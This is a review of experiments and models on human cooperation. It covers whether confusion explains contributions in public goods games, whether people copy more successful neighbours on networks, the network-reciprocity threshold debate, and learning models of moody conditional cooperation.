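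If confusion were responsible for most contributions, telling people the answer should have reduced contributions sharply. But the experiment was too small to reliably detect a difference in average contributions of less than 3.4 of the 20 tokens, or 1.6 after adjusting for players' beliefs and tables. Telling people the answer could therefore still have had a moderate effect.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave participants extra training and a quiz they had to pass to continue. People contributed more to human groupmates than to computers, and the proportions of behavioural types differed significantly between the two. Judged by a separate question asked after the quiz, 2.5 percent of people misunderstood the game in the first experiment and 4 percent in the second.

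Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74 percent of the people in the second experiment gave the wrong answer to a different question, which Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had used in 2016. The difference in wording matters:

- Wang and colleagues told players that the others had contributed 30 units in a one-shot game, and asked how much a player should contribute to maximise her own benefit.
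- The 2016 question was whether the contribution that maximises a player's earnings in a single round depends on what the others contribute.

The correct answers are "nothing" and "no". But the first question fixes the others' contributions at one level, so a player can answer it correctly and still believe that the best choice would be different if the others gave more. The second question is more abstract, and some people may answer "yes" because their earnings depend on the others, even though their best choice does not. Strømland and colleagues think that people also answer "yes" if they believe their own choice can influence the others within the same round. The 4 percent is therefore probably too low an estimate of confusion, and the 74 percent may be too high.

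Wang and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that the 2016 question isn't directly relevant to whether people misunderstand the game. They report no significant relationship between people's answers to it and their behavioural types but, as Strømland and colleagues reply, they had little chance of finding one with 72 participants. In an earlier experiment with 2,042 people, about 40 percent gave a wrong answer to a question like the one Wang and colleagues asked, even though they had also passed a quiz. Those who misunderstood also differed substantially in their behavioural types.

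Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that Wang and colleagues credit their training with reducing confusion but had no comparison group with ordinary instructions. Participants also gave substantial amounts to computers, which is odd if almost everybody understood the game. Wang and colleagues suggest that they did so mainly because of social norms. Fosgaard and Wengström would prefer a paid test of whether people know both what is best for themselves and what is best for the group, since people make mistakes about each. They add that the amount of confusion depends on how the game is described, for instance whether players take from a common fund or give to it.

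Data from Lausanne give the norms explanation some support. Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked their participants a version of the 2016 question after they had played with computers, and only 25 percent answered correctly. Of those, 69 percent had contributed to the computers before the main game, compared with 86 percent of the others. So misunderstanding makes a difference, but most people who could identify the right strategy had not followed it. Some of them may have worked it out only during the main game, but 49 percent of those who answered correctly still contributed to computers after it.

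### Where the predictions differ

Both kinds of learning predict that contributions start well above zero, fall over time and fall at different speeds for different people. Both also predict that a player gives more after her groupmates have been generous. Experimenters cannot use any of these patterns to decide between them.

Some other observations do separate them:

| Situation | Players who understand the payoffs and match others | Confused players who learn from payoffs | Result |
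|---|---|---|---|
| The screen shows others' contributions, with or without earnings | Same decline either way | Faster decline with earnings | Faster with earnings |
| One round with random computers, before and after the main game | Nothing both times | Less the second time | 41%, then 27–35% |
| Tables before and after ten rounds | No change | Lower afterwards | No significant change in Zurich |
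| The experimenter explains the best strategy | No change | Much lower contributions | No significant change, in a small sample |
| A surprise restart | A jump, if they expect others to start afresh | No jump | A jump, even with computers |

In Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment with different kinds of feedback, contributions fell significantly in 70 percent of the groups that saw only earnings and in 36 percent of those that saw only contributions.

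The single rounds with computers provide a separate check, because a player's opinion of her groupmates cannot affect what she should give to a random-number generator. Contributions to computers fell by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on what players had seen during the main game, while contributions to people fell by 13 to 28 points. The drop that carried over to computers was therefore about half as large, and it was greatest among players who had seen their earnings. Even players who had seen nothing gave the computers 9 points less the second time, presumably because they had thought about the instructions again.

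Burton-Chellew and Guérin also asked people what had motivated them in the rounds with humans. Most (54 percent) said they had wanted to make as much money as possible, 6 percent to make more than the others, 28 percent to avoid unequal outcomes, and 12 percent to help the group even at their own expense. These answers contradict the idea that nearly everyone is a fair-minded cooperator. However, the last two groups, 40 percent of players, reported a motive for contributing that has nothing to do with confusion.

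### Learning about payoffs and people at once

A player could learn about both her groupmates' behavior and her own payoffs. She might match her groupmates incompletely and, as she notices what contributing costs her, match them less and less. Arifovic and Ledyard's model already combines concern for others with selection among a player's own ideas. A change in the tables themselves would be a direct sign of such a mixture. Burton-Chellew and Guérin point out that Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral found such a change in 2020, when people's apparent preference for conditional cooperation weakened with experience. That conflicts with the stable tables in Zurich, which came from comparing different people rather than the same people at different times.

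The two kinds of learning also reinforce each other. Imagine a group that contributes 10 tokens each in the first round. In the second round, each player gives 95 percent of what she expects from the others. If she learns from her payoffs, this share falls by one percentage point in every later round. If she learns about other people, she expects them to repeat their last contribution. Otherwise she goes on expecting 10. Contributions in the tenth round would be:

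| | Expectations stay at 10 | Expectations follow the last round |
|---|---|---|
| **No learning from payoffs** | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| **Learning from payoffs** | 8.7 | 4.3 |

Learning from payoffs lowers contributions by 0.8 tokens when expectations are fixed and by 2 tokens when they are not, because each player's lower contributions also lower what the others expect. Learning from payoffs and learning what others will contribute together lower contributions by 5.2 tokens. Payoffs account for 15 percent of this fall if we introduce learning from them first and 39 percent if we introduce it second. An estimate such as Bayer and colleagues' 41 percent therefore depends partly on how the researcher divides the part of the fall that occurs only when both kinds of learning are present.

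## Do people copy more successful neighbours?

The players in that calculation learn from their own payoffs and from each other's contributions, but they do not copy anyone. Evolutionary models of behaviour within a session usually assume that people copy players who earned more. Looking for this payoff-biased imitation tests these models more directly than fitting the average curve does.

A network is the best setting for testing whether people copy more successful neighbours. Each player interacts with a few neighbours and, after every round, sees what each of them chose and earned. Experimenters can then check whether she switches to the action of a neighbour who earned more, and whether network reciprocity keeps cooperation higher in the group when the neighbours stay the same.

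### Why fixed neighbours should help

Imagine a long ring of players, each with one neighbour on either side. A cooperator pays a cost *c* for each neighbour, and each neighbour receives a benefit *b*. Players must treat both neighbours alike. Suppose a long run of cooperators borders on a long run of defectors:

| Player | Payoff | With *b* = 6 and *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator inside the cluster | 2*b* − 2*c* | 10 |
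| Cooperator at the border | *b* − 2*c* | 4 |
| Defector at the border | *b* | 6 |
| Defector further away | 0 | 0 |

Whether the cluster grows depends on how people copy. Under death-birth updating, which ignores a player's own payoff, the border cooperator copies either a cooperator with 10 or a defector with 6, and the border defector copies either a cooperator with 4 or a defector with 0. In both cases the cooperating neighbour earns 4 more, or *b* − 2*c* in general, so the cluster tends to grow if *b*/*c* is greater than 2.

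Other copying rules give different results. Under the Fermi rule, the border moves only if the two players on either side of it compare payoffs. The defector always earns 2*c* more, so the cluster tends to shrink, however large the benefit is. Under imitate-the-best, the border in this example stays where it is, because the border cooperator sees another cooperator who earned 10 and the border defector sees nobody who earned more than her 6.

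For larger neighbourhoods, the condition under death-birth updating becomes *b*/*c* > *k*, where *k* is the number of neighbours. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, give a version for prisoner's dilemmas that do not split neatly into a benefit and a cost:

(T + R − P − S) / (T + P − R − S) > *k*.

The familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 have a ratio of 7/3, which is enough for two neighbours but not for three.

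If the experimenter reshuffles the neighbours after every round, clusters cannot last. Comparing fixed and reshuffled neighbours therefore tests network reciprocity, but imperfectly, because fixed neighbours can also reward and punish each other's past behaviour. That could raise cooperation without any copying.

### Four hundred students on small grids

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) set out to measure how people copy. They recruited 400 biology students in Kiel, Cologne and Bonn and divided them into 25 groups of 16. The computer placed each group on a 4 × 4 grid with opposite edges joined, so that everyone had four neighbours. In each of 25 rounds, students made a single choice that applied to four prisoner's dilemmas, one with each neighbour. The possible payoffs in each game were 40, 30, 10 and 0 cents. Students then saw their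 own payoff and each neighbour's choice and payoff. In 15 groups, students kept the same neighbours throughout. In the other ten, everyone moved to a random position after every round. The students knew which arrangement they were in.

Cooperation started at 70.0 percent with fixed neighbours and 70.6 percent with reshuffled ones, then fell in both arrangements. The two differed significantly only in round 4, and that difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of rounds compared. They found no stable clusters of cooperators.

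Across 5,760 individual choices from the groups with fixed neighbours, players were more likely to switch actions when the most successful neighbour who had chosen the other action was further ahead of them in earnings. Fitting the Fermi formula gave β = 1.20, with payoffs in euros. At that value, a player copies a neighbour who earned 50 cents more with probability 65 percent, and one who earned the same with probability 50 percent. This response to payoffs is real but modest, far weaker than if players always copied their most successful neighbour.

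Cooperators were also more likely than defectors to switch when payoffs were equal. Separate curves for the two groups put the chances at 53 percent for cooperators and 31 percent for defectors. If players compared only payoffs, the chances would be the same.

To measure exploration, Traulsen and colleagues looked at cases where a player and all four neighbours had chosen the same action, leaving no other action to copy. Defectors among defectors switched to cooperation 25 percent of the time, and cooperators among cooperators switched to defection 28 percent of the time. The second figure is based on only 45 cases, because full cooperation was rare. Both rates are much higher than theorists usually assume.

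Random choices at the rate estimated from the experiment would remove the effect of fixed neighbours. In the first rounds, 38 percent of choices did not match the action of the most successful player in the neighbourhood. A random choice between two actions matches half the time, so a mismatch rate of 38 percent implies that people were choosing at random about 76 percent of the time. The mismatch rate fell by about 4 percent a round, to roughly 15 percent by the end. When Traulsen and colleagues simulated players who chose randomly at these rates and otherwise imitated the best, average cooperation followed the experiment closely. Keeping the simulated neighbours fixed made almost no difference.

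But "random" here means only that copying does not explain the choice. A cooperator with four cooperating neighbours earns €1.20 and would earn €1.60 by defecting if the neighbours kept cooperating, which she can notice without seeing anyone else defect. A defector among defectors earns €0.40 and may switch to restart cooperation or out of dissatisfaction. Traulsen and colleagues acknowledge that people may be thinking ahead in such cases.

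### Why three quarters of choices look like imitation

Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the same data and included the reshuffled groups. The two arrangements did not differ significantly in the level of cooperation, its rate of decline, the effect of payoff gaps on switching, or the amount of exploration. The estimated difference in cooperation grew to about 3 percentage points by round 25, which is within the margin of error.

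About 75 percent of all choices matched the previous action of the most successful neighbour, and the share rose during the game. This is not strong evidence of copying, because the most successful neighbour was nearly always a defector, so anyone who defected for any reason appeared to be imitating the best. The curve for apparent imitation is almost identical to the curve for defection.

People's choices can often match the top earner's even if they copy nobody. Suppose people defect 70 percent of the time, whatever their neighbours do, and a defector is the top earner in 95 percent of neighbourhoods. Their choices will match the top earner's 68 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05).

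The researchers used a randomisation test to estimate how much matching to expect by chance in the experimental data. They kept each player's sequence of choices but assigned her random neighbours, which removed any real influence between neighbours, and repeated this 10,000 times. Apparent imitation was only slightly higher in the experiment than in the randomised data, but the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.001 for fixed neighbours and p = 0.028 for reshuffled ones).

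The students' choices depended a little on what their neighbours had done, but this need not mean that they copied successful neighbours. A player who defects because a neighbour has just exploited her also ends up doing what the top earner did.

The 2012 paper also reports simulations of three rules fitted to the data: imitate-the-best with exploration, the Fermi rule with exploration, and moody conditional cooperation, in which a player's response to her neighbours depends on her own last action. None produced more cooperation with fixed neighbours than with reshuffled ones, even on a grid of 10,000 players. Fixed neighbours increased cooperation only when simulated players imitated the best and hardly ever explored.

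*Does human imitate successful behaviors immediately?* compared how often people switched to an action that had just succeeded for a neighbour with how often they switched to one without an example to follow. If people copy success as well as explore, they should switch more often in the first case. The two frequencies were about the same, which suggests that imitation played little part.

### Larger networks and longer games

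Sixteen players may be too few for clusters to form, and 25 rounds may be too short an experiment. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a comment on the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, presents simulations in which average payoffs fall at first and recover only after about 40 rounds. Payoffs recovered only when simulated players also interacted with themselves, which the students did not do. The comment recommends at least 60 rounds, or payoffs that make the recovery happen sooner. In simulations closer to the students' game, exploration raised average payoffs over the first 25 rounds, so people may have explored because it raised their payoffs.

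In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) ran a larger and longer experiment in Madrid, with 169 students on a 13 × 13 grid, each with eight neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector facing a cooperator earned 10, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing. Cooperating with a defector therefore earned no less than defecting, so these payoffs favoured cooperation more than those of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The same students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with reshuffled neighbours, and 58 with a new set of fixed neighbours.

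Cooperation started above 50 percent and fell to a fairly steady level after about 25 rounds. With reshuffled neighbours it stayed near 20 percent. It rose to 32 percent at the start of the last part, much like the restart effect in public goods games, then fell again. After each initial decline, cooperation was about as low with fixed neighbours as with reshuffled ones.

Simulated players who imitated their best neighbour on the same grid ended up with either no cooperation or almost complete cooperation, depending on the starting conditions, and never settled near the level seen in the experiment. More than 70 percent of the students' choices looked like imitation of the best neighbour, but in this experiment that share was not significantly higher than chance in the randomisation test. In a questionnaire afterwards, no student claimed to have copied the best neighbour.

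Many of the students couldn't have been copying much, because they hardly ever changed their action. In the last part, 33 of the 169 defected in every round, and another 36 defected more than two thirds of the time whatever the situation. There was also little to gain from changing, because players who mostly cooperated, mostly defected or responded to their neighbours earned similar amounts over the whole part, even though defectors usually earned the most within a single round.

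One weakness of the Madrid comparison is that everybody played the fixed grid first, so they had already seen cooperation fail when the reshuffled rounds began. The German comparison doesn't have this problem because each student played under only one arrangement.

Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues used far larger networks in 2012. According to Rand and colleagues, high-school students played on either a grid with four neighbours each or an irregular network with 3.13 neighbours on average. Cooperation was low on both. But the experiment was run only once on each network, so it provides only two independent observations, however many students took part.

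### Showing and hiding what neighbours earned

All these experiments gave players information they could have used for copying. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* recommends varying what players can see, which is a better test.

In 2007, Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel varied what players could see of their neighbours' payoffs. *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020) explains that some players saw each neighbour's payoff, while others saw only the average payoffs of nearby cooperators and defectors. Behaviour did not differ between the two groups, and cooperation was lower than theory predicted. Kirchkamp and Nagel also kept the payoff rule secret, which should have given players an unusually good reason to look at what worked for others. Their result is often cited as evidence against imitation. Grujić and Lenaerts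 object that both groups could see which action was earning more, so both could copy it.

In their own experiment, in Brussels, 144 people played 50 rounds on 4 × 4 grids with fixed neighbours and payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0 points. Everyone saw their neighbours' actions, but only players in five of the nine groups also saw what their neighbours had earned. Players in the other four groups could not work out those earnings, because they depended on the actions of neighbours' neighbours whom the players never saw.

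In both versions, cooperation started at 50 percent and fell to around 30 percent after about ten rounds. Neither the distribution of cooperation across players nor the distribution of earnings differed significantly between the versions.

The way people switched did differ. These probabilities follow from the regression that Grujić and Lenaerts report:

| Neighbours' payoff compared with the player's | Chance that she switches, payoffs hidden | Chance that she switches, payoffs visible |
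|---|---|---|
| 10 points lower | 24% | 18% |
| Equal | 29% | 29% |
| 10 points higher | 35% | 44% |
| 20 points higher | 41% | 60% |

Large gaps affected players much more when the gaps were visible. Cooperators became more likely to switch to defection, and defectors to keep defecting. This is the clearest evidence that neighbours' success influences people in a social dilemma.

The column for hidden payoffs shows that players were also more likely to switch when their neighbours were further ahead, even though they could not see this. A player whose neighbours have done much better has usually earned little herself, and may have several defectors around her. Either could make her switch. The effect of payoff gaps was about two fifths as large in the hidden version as in the visible one. Part of the response that Traulsen and colleagues measured in Germany, where payoffs were always visible,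 may therefore have nothing to do with copying.

Grujić and Lenaerts caution that players who know a neighbour earned more may not use the information to copy her. A large gap in earnings might instead provoke a stronger emotional reaction, and a cooperator who starts defecting out of anger looks just like one who imitates a defector. They also considered whether people learn faster with less information, but thought this unlikely because cooperation fell at a similar speed in both versions. Their analysis covers average behaviour, so it doesn't show how many individuals responded to the gaps.

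The regressions also treat 7,200 choices as independent, although they came from 144 people in nine groups whose members influenced one another, so the results look more certain than they are. This may explain an apparent conflict within the paper. The distributions of cooperation were statistically indistinguishable, but a regression on single choices found significantly less cooperation when payoffs were visible, roughly 33 percent against 40 percent midway through the game.

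A defector who sees a cooperator earning more should start cooperating if she copies success, but anger gives her no reason to. Such cases are uncommon in these experiments because defectors usually earn more. Most apparent copying is therefore of defection, which anger could also explain. Similarly, cooperation in public goods games declines faster when players see each groupmate's earnings, but either copying or anger could be the cause.

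People do seem to copy more successful players in at least one other kind of game. In a 2007 market experiment by Jose Apesteguia and colleagues, cited by Grujić and Lenaerts, players imitated competitors who had earned more, and did so more strongly when the gap was larger. But players in a market don't feel betrayed by the rivals whose output they copy, as they might in a social dilemma.

### Two experiments in which fixed neighbours helped

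Rand and colleagues suspected that earlier experimenters had chosen payoffs too unfavourable for network reciprocity. The benefit-to-cost ratio was 3 in the German experiment, where players had four neighbours, and 5.67 in the Madrid experiment, where they had eight. Theory predicts no lasting benefit from fixed neighbours in either case.

They first recruited 109 Yale students and placed them on rings where each student had two neighbours. The ratio was 6, three times the threshold. Over 50 rounds, cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when they were reshuffled. The difference was significant by the second half of the game (p = 0.039).

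The researchers then recruited 1,163 people online for games of 15 rounds. They tested every combination of a ratio of 2, 4 or 6 with 2, 4 or 6 neighbours, and ran four sessions of about 24 people for each. Cooperation levelled off in the second half in the three combinations above the threshold, but kept falling in the others. Cooperation in the last round was significantly higher above the threshold than exactly at it, and did not differ significantly between combinations at the threshold and below it. The results held after the researchers controlled for the ratio itself, so they do not simply reflect people cooperating more when cooperation does more good.

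Cooperators clustered together as the theory predicts. The researchers measured clustering as the average share of cooperators' neighbours who cooperated, minus the same share for defectors. This difference was significantly above zero only when the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators when the ratio was at or below that threshold, but not when it was above. Reshuffling the neighbours removed these advantages for cooperators even when the ratio was above the threshold.

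Exploration was also less common than in Germany:

| Experiment | Cooperators among cooperators who defect next | Defectors among defectors who cooperate next |
|---|---|---|
| German grids | 28% | 25% |
| Online rings, at or below the threshold | 14.1% | 15.7% |
| Online rings, above the threshold | 5.1% | 17.4% |

In the online games, the threshold significantly affected only the first kind of switch, the kind that breaks up clusters. If exploration were a fixed tendency to try things at random, it would not depend on the payoffs this way. Rand and colleagues suggest that the German students may have explored so much because they correctly judged that their game was a poor one for cooperation.

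Li, Jusup and colleagues (2018), in *Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments*, found an even larger effect with students in Tianjin and Kunming. The median player cooperated in 38 percent of 50 rounds with two fixed neighbours on a ring, but in only 4 percent when the computer drew two new opponents every round. Cooperation with the fixed neighbours rose slightly after the first ten rounds. Players who cooperated more earned more with fixed neighbours but less with changing opponents. With four fixed neighbours, the median was only 9 percent.

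Punishment, the main subject of the study, did not increase cooperation on the ring. Median cooperation was 37 percent when players could also pay to reduce a neighbour's earnings.

### The disagreement over the threshold

The experiments can be compared using the formula for general payoffs:

| Experiment | Ratio | Neighbours | Result with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 3 | 4 | Declined, as with reshuffling |
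| Grujić and colleagues (2010) | 5.67 | 8 | Declined to about the reshuffled level |
| Kirchkamp and Nagel | 5 | 4 or 10 | Lower than theory predicts |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 5.67 | 4, or 3.13 on average | Low |
| Rand and colleagues | 2 to 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | Stable only above the threshold |
| Li and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 38%, against 4% with reshuffling |
| Li and colleagues | 2 | 4 | 9% |
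| Grujić and Lenaerts | 5 | 4 | Declined to about 30%, no reshuffled comparison |

Most of the failures are below the threshold, as Rand and colleagues argue. They attribute the two earlier exceptions to unusual features of the experiments. Kirchkamp and Nagel's players did not know the payoff rule and may have explored a great deal to discover it. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once, and their teenage players may also have explored more.

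Grujić and Lenaerts chose their payoffs with this dispute in mind. They set the benefit-to-cost ratio at 5, above the number of neighbours each player had, which was four. Players knew the rules, and in five groups they could see everybody's payoffs. Grujić and Lenaerts expected 45 to 60 percent cooperation but observed between 30 and 40 percent. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators. The researchers concluded that the proposed condition may need revision.

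Exploration could explain the theory's failures, because it raises the ratio that cooperators need. Rand and colleagues calculate that with 5.1 percent exploration, the ratio must exceed 3.35 with two neighbours and 4.99 with four. If the four-neighbour figure also applies on a grid, the Brussels game was only just above the threshold, and slightly more exploration would have put it below. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because exploration depends partly on how well cooperation is going, so nobody can know the required ratio until the experiment is over.

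Li and colleagues present the Chinese result as confirmation of the earlier finding, but their ratio of 2 with two neighbours is exactly at the threshold, where Rand and colleagues' condition is not met. In Rand and colleagues' online games with the same ratio and number of neighbours, cooperation was no more successful than below the threshold. The Chinese games lasted 50 rounds instead of 15, which might matter if people need time to establish cooperation. Li and colleagues also ran only two sessions of each kind, and Rand and colleagues criticise Gracia-Lázaro's study for having only two independent observations.

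Even among perfect imitators, the benefit-to-cost ratio needed for cooperation to spread depends partly on how often each player reconsiders their strategy. In the simulations of *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, where some players have more neighbours than others, cooperation can spread at ratios below the average number of neighbours if the well-connected players reconsider less often.

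### Stable cooperation without copying

Even if the threshold is roughly right, that would not show that people copy, because reciprocity can produce the same condition. Suppose each player cooperates with a probability equal to the share of her neighbours who cooperated in the last round. Cooperating costs a player *kc* now and raises the probability that each of her *k* neighbours cooperates in the next round by 1/*k*. Each neighbour who cooperates gives her *b*, so her expected return in that round is *k* × (1/*k*) × *b* = *b*, which exceeds the cost if *b*/*c* exceeds *k*. Later rounds add to this return, so in a long game cooperating could be profitable at or even somewhat below the threshold. This might be why cooperation did so well over 50 rounds in China.

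Rand and colleagues argue against explaining cooperation by reciprocity, because players in the earlier network experiments also met the same neighbours repeatedly and cooperation still declined. This shows that repetition alone is not enough. But reciprocity also earns players less when the benefit of cooperation is small or they have many neighbours, so it could have failed in those experiments and still explain cooperation in the successful ones.

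They do discuss other explanations for their result. When *b*/*c* is greater than *k*, a cooperator with only one cooperating neighbour still earns more than zero in the round. Someone who is willing to cooperate as long as she doesn't lose money will then keep cooperating, and so will someone who repeats whatever has been satisfactory. Neither needs to know what anyone else earned.

Simulations support the second possibility. In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, 100 simulated players, each with two neighbours, adjust their behaviour by comparing their own payoffs with an aspiration level. At a ratio of 6, they cooperate more with fixed neighbours than with reshuffled ones, as the Yale students did. At a ratio of 2, the advantage disappears, as it did in most of the experiments but not the Chinese one.

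The explanations predict different results when the experimenter hides neighbours' payoffs. Rand and colleagues would not expect stable cooperation in that case, even above the threshold, because people could no longer copy their more successful neighbours. If people instead reciprocate or learn from their own payoffs, hiding their neighbours' payoffs should make little difference. The Brussels experiment comes closest to this test, and cooperation there was no lower when payoffs were hidden. But cooperation fell to around 30 percent in both versions, so there was little stable cooperation for hiding payoffs to reduce. Repeating the Yale game with hidden payoffs would be a much stronger test.

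## Can individual learning produce conditional cooperation?

A player who cooperates again after her neighbours have cooperated may be reciprocating, or she may just be repeating an action that earned her a good payoff. Network experiments provide a further clue about which it is, because people's response to their neighbours depends on their own last action.

### Moody conditional cooperation

Grujić and colleagues first noticed moody conditional cooperation in an experiment with students in Madrid. They sorted the students' choices by whether the student had cooperated in the previous round and how many neighbours had. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. In the last part of the experiment, the chance was above 50 percent if at least three of the eight neighbours had. Students who had just defected were unlikely to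 cooperate whatever their neighbours had done, and slightly less likely if many neighbours had cooperated. The researchers called the pattern "moody" because they treated a player's last action as a sign of the player's mood.

The description did not fit everyone. In the first part of the experiment, 125 students responded to their neighbours in this way, but only 91 did in the last part. Over the same period, the number who defected in every round rose from 15 to 33.

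*A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2014) found the moody pattern in Madrid, in the German experiment, and on a grid of 625 players in Zaragoza. Players who had just cooperated responded most strongly to their neighbours in the German experiment, where those surrounded by defectors seldom cooperated again. The payoffs may explain this, because cooperating with a defector cost players 10 cents in the German experiment and nothing in the Spanish ones.

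To check whether the pattern was due to chance, the researchers again moved the players to random positions on the grid. When they left out the first two rounds, the response to neighbours disappeared, so the response depended on who a player's real neighbours were. But people who had just cooperated were still more likely to cooperate than people who had just defected.

That second result is weak evidence for moods. Moving players around leaves each person's sequence of choices intact, and some people cooperate more than others. As in Wilcox's work on differences between players, a group of people with different but fixed habits will seem to repeat their last action. The Madrid researchers reduced this problem by removing students who nearly always chose the same action, and the pattern remained among the others.

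The 2014 comparison also cast doubt on the evidence for copying. Simulated moody cooperators, who ignore payoffs, seemed to switch more often the more a neighbour out-earned them, much as the German students did. Simulated players who copied by the Fermi rule did not show the moody pattern. The apparent copying in Germany could therefore be a side effect of people responding to their neighbours' actions, although the later Brussels experiment suggests that visible payoffs also have some influence.

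Moody conditional cooperation could also explain why fixed neighbours so often failed to increase cooperation. In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, Gracia-Lázaro (2012) modelled a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, and found the same level of cooperation on very different networks.

### Letting the conditional rule change

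Earlier work with the replicator equation had found that moody cooperators and free riders could coexist only in very small groups. Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, therefore looked for another process that could sustain moody cooperation. They count at least five experiments that found the moody pattern, including one with visitors aged 17 to 87 at a fair in Barcelona.

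Each player in the simulations is described by three numbers, *p*, *q* and *r*. After defecting, she cooperates with probability *q*. After cooperating, she cooperates again with probability *px* + *r*, where *x* is the share of her neighbours who cooperated. The 1,000 players start with random values of *p*, *q* and *r* and revise them after every round. They play on a grid, on a network where a few players have very many neighbours, or with neighbours who change every round.

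| How players revise their numbers | Cooperation in the long run | What happens to the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Copy neighbours, guided by payoffs | Depends on the network, often zero | Usually one set survives, and it differs from run to run |
| Copy a random neighbour | Close to the starting level | One set survives by chance |
| Move towards the best response to neighbours' last actions | Zero on every network | *q* and *r* fall to zero |
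| Reinforcement, with aspirations between P and R | About 30% on every network | They settle around the same values from any start |

Only reinforcement learning matched all the experimental results, and its values converged close to those fitted to real players. Under imitate-the-best, *q* and *r* also converged, but only on a grid. A reinforcement learner compares her payoff with her aspiration level and adjusts the values that apply to her situation. For example, if she cooperates twice in a row and the second round satisfies her, she raises *p* and *r*.

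The result held under several changes to the model. When aspirations adjusted to experience, cooperation settled around 20 percent, still without a network effect. When 20 or 40 percent of the players always defected, cooperation fell to 25 or 20 percent respectively, but the learners' numbers stayed the same. The model failed if players learned so fast that their numbers never settled.

The version that works is individual learning applied to a rule instead of to single actions. Cimini and Sánchez call this an evolutionary explanation, but nothing passes from one player to another. They also point out that the network has no effect because these learners do not use their neighbours' payoffs or copy their rules.

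### Conditional behaviour without a conditional rule

The Bush-Mosteller learners of Ezaki and colleagues have no rule about neighbours at all and see only their own payoffs.

Take the learner from the earlier worked example, with an aspiration level of 0.5, but suppose she currently intends to cooperate only 20 percent of the time. As in most of the simulations, she also does the opposite of what she intends in a fifth of rounds. Her chance of cooperating in the next round is:

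| Cooperating neighbours, out of four | If she has just cooperated | If she has just defected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 50% | 23% |
| 4 | 69% | 21% |

Cooperating among cooperators earns her 3, far above her aspiration level, so she becomes much more likely to cooperate. Defecting among cooperators earns her 5, which reinforces defection even more strongly, but her intention to cooperate was already low and has little room to fall. The second column therefore rises steeply while the third declines only slightly, which is the moody pattern.

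Across a whole population, players who have just cooperated tend to be those who were already more likely to cooperate. They therefore cooperate again more often than players who have just defected cooperate, even when no neighbour has cooperated, as in the experiments.

The pattern appeared when aspirations were between S and P (0 and 1 here) and players reacted strongly enough to payoffs. It did not depend on the grid, and it persisted when up to half the players always defected. Ezaki and colleagues also simulated a four-person public goods game with the Zurich returns, for which they had to add a threshold above which a contribution counts as cooperative. Players showed both ordinary and moody conditional cooperation when the threshold was between 10 and 40 percent of the endowment, but they responded only weakly to others when it was 50 percent.

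Directional learning produced neither pattern over a wide range of settings. This is understandable, because a directional learner reacts to the change in her payoff since the previous round. Her neighbours' cooperation raises the level of her payoff, but she cannot tell from the level alone which way to move.

### Was the pattern built into the first model?

Ezaki and colleagues argue that Cimini and Sánchez's model could hardly have failed to produce moody cooperation. Its learner always adjusts *p* and *r* together, and by the same rule. Each adjustment therefore shrinks the difference between them. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a stimulus of 0.5, for instance, every adjustment removes 5 percent of the gap. Once the two numbers are equal, her probability of cooperating after cooperating is

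*px* + *r* = *p*(1 + *x*).

This doubles as *x* goes from 0 to 1 for any *p* other than 0. If *p* = 0, she never cooperates twice in a row. So if cooperation survives among these learners, it has to look conditional.

The criticism is correct about the rising line, but the equations do not fix the level of cooperation or the values of the numbers in advance. Cimini and Sánchez also tried letting the probability of cooperating after defection depend on neighbours, and players learned only a weak dependence. They suspected that even this came from how they had written the learning rule.

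The two models also differ in which outcomes satisfy people. Cimini and Sánchez's model requires aspirations between P and R, so that mutual defection disappoints players, which corresponds to win-stay, lose-shift. The model of Ezaki and colleagues requires aspirations between S and P, so that only being exploited disappoints them. This corresponds to a noisy version of GRIM.

Their argument for GRIM is simplest with one partner. A moody cooperator cooperates again after mutual cooperation and defects after being exploited. After defecting, she makes the same choice next whether or not her partner cooperated. If she returned to cooperation in both cases, payoffs of 1 and 5 would both have to disappoint her while a payoff of 3 satisfied her, which is impossible. So she must keep defecting, and 0 is the only payoff that disappoints her.

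Win-stay, lose-shift also makes a wrong prediction in the simulations. Among defectors, people cooperate more often after cooperating than after defecting. But if we raise the aspiration level of the learner in the table to 2, she cooperates 24 percent of the time after cooperating among defectors and 50 percent of the time after defecting among them, because the payoff from mutual defection is now below her aspiration level.

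Cimini and Sánchez can avoid this problem because their players already have a conditional rule, and the aspiration level only has to sustain cooperation. The two researchers consider an aspiration level below P questionable, and in their simulations it led to universal defection when neighbours changed every round. Ezaki and colleagues' learners cannot all defect for long because they act against their intentions in a fifth of rounds, which keeps cooperation from falling below 20 percent, although Ezaki and colleagues report similar results with other error rates.

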